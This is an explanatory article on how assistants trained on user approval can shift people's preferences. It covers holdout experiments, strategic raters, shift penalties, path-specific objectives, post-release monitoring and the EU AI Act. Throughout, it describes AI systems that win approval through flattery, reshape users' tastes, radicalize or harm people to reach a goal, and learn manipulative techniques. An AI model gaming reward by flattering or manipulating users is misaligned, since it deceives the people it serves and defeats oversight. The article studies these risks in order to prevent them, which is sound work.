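Later judgments can mislead because people's standards may have changed. People who have come to like flattery will approve of last month's flattering replies, just as Bob approved of the conspiracy theories once he believed them. Standards can also rise. After using a better assistant for a month, people may rate all its replies more harshly, making a good update look disappointing.

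To detect such a change, both groups can rate the same old replies at the start and again a month later. Because the replies stay the same, ratings that move apart between the groups mean that the people have changed. The check doesn't show whether the change is welcome, and it assumes that standards for the old replies moved as much as standards for the new ones.

### A decision with two answers

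Suppose a company predicts from its old logs that an update will raise approval by 8 points. It gives the update to 10,000 people and compares them with a holdout group of 10,000. Each person rates one reply immediately and again a month later.

| | Holdout group | With the update | Gain | f, against the forecast of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | 60% | 69% | 9 points | 0.125 |
| Judgment a month later | 58% | 60% | 2 points | −0.75 |

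For immediate approval, the feedback parameter f is 9 / 8 − 1 = 0.125, so the update did slightly better than the logs predicted. For the later judgment, f is 2 / 8 − 1 = −0.75, so the update produced only a quarter of the predicted gain.

The immediate result supports releasing the update and continuing to train on thumbs-up ratings. The later result supports keeping the update in a trial and not training on those ratings until the company knows why the gain shrank. A gain of 2 points might still justify a release if the update did no harm, so the company needs to decide beforehand how large a gain is enough. If it had required at least 4 points after a month, the update would fail, because the margin of error puts the later gain between about 0.6 and 3.4 points. With only 1,000 people in each group, that range would be about −2.3 to 6.3 points, which is too wide to show whether the update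 met the requirement or helped at all.

The company cannot conclude from the value of −0.75 that people became careless because the assistant was better. The old logs recorded immediate approval, so part of the gap may come from comparing a forecast of immediate approval with a measurement of something else. As with anti-lock brakes, finding the cause requires other data.

| Explanation | Immediate gain among people who also answered a month later | Change in the same people's ratings of old replies | Whose later judgments fall |
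|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | About 9 points | Same in both groups | Mainly people who acted on the reply |
| Preference shift | About 9 points | Differs between the groups | Also people who never used the reply |
| Changed mix of users | About 2 points | Same in both groups | Almost nobody's |

If the mix of respondents has changed, many of the people who liked the update never answered the later question. The company could check by paying a random sample of nonrespondents to answer it. If people regret their ratings, they should be able to describe specific events in interviews, such as an offended client or an error that someone found after a report was sent.

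Suppose instead that the groups gave the old replies the same ratings at the start, but a month later people with the update approve 50% of them and the holdout group approves 57%. The update has made people 7 points harder to please. Adding those points to the later gain of 2 brings it back to 9, which makes the case for releasing the update much stronger. If the update had made people 7 points more lenient, subtracting those points would turn the gain of 2 into a loss of 5.

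Several of these explanations may be true at once, but the comparisons would still show which has the largest effect. Each has a different remedy. The remedy for regret is to train on later judgments, and the remedy for a changed mix of users is to find the missing ones. If preferences have shifted, developers have to decide whether people want the change.

### Learning how people respond

A company that has measured how users responded to one update may want to predict how they will respond to the next. It would need to estimate the distribution map, which links each possible model to the data that would result from deploying it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a procedure that deploys a varied set of models, fits a map to the resulting data, and chooses the model with the lowest error according to that map.

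In the earlier video example, users wanted 10 clips a day plus half the number they saw. Suppose the service shows random groups of users 0, 4 or 8 clips and finds that they then want 10, 12 and 14. A straight line fits these results perfectly and puts the stable point at 20. But if nobody ever wants more than 16 clips, the true stable point is 16. More data on the same three groups would reduce random error but could not correct the line, because the estimated map has the wrong shape beyond the tested range. One remedy is to choose the model that does best in the worst case across all the maps close to the estimated one, but this helps only if the true map is among them.

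Measuring too early causes a different error. Suppose only half of the people shown 8 clips have responded when the service measures. The whole group's average want is then 12 instead of 14, so the estimated pull is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the predicted stable point is about 13 instead of 20. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when people respond slowly and the company has to learn from real deployments.

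Data from a single model can also be uninformative, however much a company collects. If an assistant has always written briskly to managers and warmly to students, the company can't learn from its log how managers respond to warmth. To find out, it has to vary the style at random for some managers.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no distribution map collected from real deployments. Such a map would cover only the models someone had tried, and trying many could be expensive or unethical. Researchers usually take real data and add an invented rule for how people react, so their experiments test whether a method can use a map but not whether anyone can obtain one.

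A company could also skip the map, make small random changes to the deployed model and move in whichever direction works better. Lee and Zrnic prove that such a method can track the best model even as outside conditions change, if the error is convex once people's response is taken into account. Their bound on the extra error grows with the number of parameters, so the method is better suited to adjusting a few settings, such as the length and warmth of replies, than to adjusting all the parameters of a language model.

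### Raters with something to gain

If raters answer strategically, a map fitted to their ratings will reflect that strategy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to steer the final model. It defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can ever get a better result by misreporting.

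One of their examples shows how a user can gain by misreporting preferences. Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. A balanced style scores 0.5 on both, while a terse style scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both report their preferences honestly, the balanced style has a total value of 1 and the terse style 0.75, so the company chooses the balanced one. If Ana pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, the balanced style appears to be worth 0 to her and 0.5 to Ben. Its total falls to 0.5, so the company chooses the terse one. Ana's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

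A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best possible model in the worst case. They treat each possible model as a candidate in an election. A classic theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed candidates. Either rule can select a bad model, because the one voter may disagree with everyone else and the two candidates may both be bad.

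The alternative method uses medians to reduce what raters can gain by lying. Suppose five raters want to give warmth a weight of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both the average and the median are 2. If the last rater claims to want 14, the average rises to 4 but the median stays at 2. The method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each quality, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the model whose worst plausible score is highest.

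Raters can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imperfect. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The proof also assumes that a rater's score is a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the company can adjust each quality independently, for example making replies shorter without making them colder. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results but do not test them with real raters.

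The method works better with paid raters, who can each judge hundreds of prepared examples, than with ordinary users, who rarely rate anything. It addresses people who want to change the model for everyone, but taking a median across listeners does not address the music listeners who pressed "like" strategically to get better songs for themselves.

A simpler precaution is to collect some ratings that can't affect what the rater gets. A company could recruit a panel like the music listeners who expected no personal recommendations, and promise not to use the panel's answers to personalize anything. These ratings would be less strategic, though perhaps also less careful, since the panelists would have less at stake.

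None of these methods addresses a change in what people want. An honest rater whose tastes the assistant has changed will report their new tastes.

### Penalizing the change

A company can also train the assistant to avoid changing people. A shift penalty subtracts an estimate of the change from the score that training maximizes:

score = approval − λ × shift

The shift is the distance between what people want with the assistant and what they would have wanted under some baseline, and λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted for each unit of shift. Suppose a brisk assistant gets 70 points of approval and shifts tastes by 10 units, while a more varied one gets 66 and shifts them by 2. With λ at 0.25, the brisk assistant scores 67.5 and the varied one 65.5. With λ at 1, they score 60 and 64. The choice changes at λ = 0.5, where the company would give up half a point of approval to avoid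 one unit of shift.

The company has to choose both λ and the baseline by judgment, because no data can determine what they should be. Simulated tests suggest that a company could estimate the shift well enough for a penalty to work, but only if its assumptions about how people's choices follow from what they want are roughly right.

A penalty for changing people's initial preferences can also bring back reward lock-in. Ashton and Franklin warn that a system could trap people in preferences they would like to lose. For example, if someone asks a writing assistant to help them learn to enjoy formal prose, the assistant's success would count as a fault under a strong penalty.

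Shortening the assistant's planning horizon does not require estimating what anyone wants, but the assistant can still earn reward from clickbait and may still learn to influence later steps.

### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that neither rewards nor penalizes the system for changing people. A reply can earn approval by meeting the user's present standards or by changing the standards the user applies to later replies. A path-specific objective counts only approval earned in the first way.

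In one method, the designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that its proper state is hard to specify and a system could easily do harm by manipulating it. Here the delicate part is what the user wants. The system then scores each action by the approval the action would earn if the user's wants developed as they would have under some default action.

The table compares three invented assistants over two months. One is frank, and the other two flatter people, who gradually come to like the flattery. The path-specific total is calculated as if people's tastes stayed as they were in the first month.

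| | Frank | Flattering, disliked at first | Flattering, liked at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the first month | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| Approval in the second month | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary total | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Path-specific total | 120 | 110 | 130 |

Ordinary training ranks both flattering assistants above the frank one. A path-specific objective rejects the flattering assistant that people disliked at first, because its advantage came entirely from changing their tastes. The objective removes the incentive to change people, but it doesn't prevent the change. It still selects the flattering assistant that people liked from the start, and their tastes then shift as a side effect.

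Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will keep blocking the short way whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. But if it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short way, because the path is now clear.

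This flexibility is awkward for preferences because it can leave the system with no incentive to reverse a change in them. Suppose the designer assumes Bob's outlook will stay as it is at the time of each decision. While Bob has his original outlook, the system has no incentive to show him conspiracy theories. If he comes to believe them for some other reason, the system will score its actions by his new outlook and show him more. Unlike a system that serves his initial wants, it has no incentive to keep him from changing again, but it also has none to help him return to his original outlook.

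The researchers tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in interests compared with ordinary training, and lost little accuracy. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

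Some drift remained under every method, and even random recommendations caused some because of how the simulation works. Farquhar and colleagues therefore stress that their method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to be harmful. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly robust to such side effects, since people already face influence from many directions. But they also describe a person for whom the most interesting content is radicalizing. A system designed only to interest that person could still radicalize them.

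The calculation is also hard to do with real people. It requires the approval someone would give after a month of flattery if their tastes had developed as they would have without the flattery, and nobody can observe that combination. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. In a simulation, the designer can set the user's tastes, but a company would have to rely on a model of its users, which is hard to estimate.

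Ashton and Franklin object that path-specific objectives, like shift penalties, can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

### Watching after release

Any of these safeguards can fail, so a company has to keep measuring after release. Dean and colleagues found in 2024 that mathematical models of recommenders had mostly been used to anticipate and control effects on users, and less to monitor them. The company could keep a small holdout group, have that group and other users rate the same set of old replies every month, and contact a sample of people who have left. For an assistant that people are supposed to supervise, it could also plant occasional errors and count how many of them users catch.

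The company should decide in advance what result would lead it to withdraw the assistant, because once a bad result arrives, people at the company have reasons to explain it away, and another measure will often look good. For example, a rule that gave expert testers a veto could have delayed OpenAI's sycophantic update.

The rule also has to allow for repeated testing. If a harmless assistant has a 5% chance of failing each monthly check, and the checks are independent, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year. Requiring two failures in a row cuts that to under 3%, but delays action on a real problem by at least a month. Checks that question the same people every month are not independent, so the true figures would differ.

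Withdrawing an update may not undo the change it caused, as the experiment on X suggests. If a change is likely to last, the company should set a stricter threshold and give the update to fewer people at first.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has one rule on feedback loops and another on manipulation. The feedback-loop rule, in Article 15, applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

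This duty does not apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed it along with the other duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the deadline for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement is now December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The Act is also expected to take full effect in 2028 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

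Article 15 would cover a system that ranks job applicants and keeps learning from which ones recruiters interview. It would not normally cover a general writing assistant, which is high-risk only if someone uses it for a listed purpose. Because the rule concerns biased outputs, even a high-risk system could change what people want without clearly breaking it. For example, an assistant whose users have come to prefer its style may predict their tastes accurately and without bias.

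Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, and its original bans took effect on February 2, 2025. It prohibits subliminal techniques, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, that meet three conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

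The 2026 amendment also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. According to Data Protection Report, national authorities received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but enforcement can begin in practice only where a country has set up its authority.

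A gradual change in taste would rarely meet the conditions in Article 5, because it can happen without causing significant harm or impairing anyone's ability to decide. An assistant that had learned to encourage gambling in people with an addiction would come much closer to meeting them. It is less clear whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if the assistant learned it in training and nobody at the company intended it. Neither article requires a company to keep a holdout group, but one could provide evidence of what a group of people would otherwise have decided.
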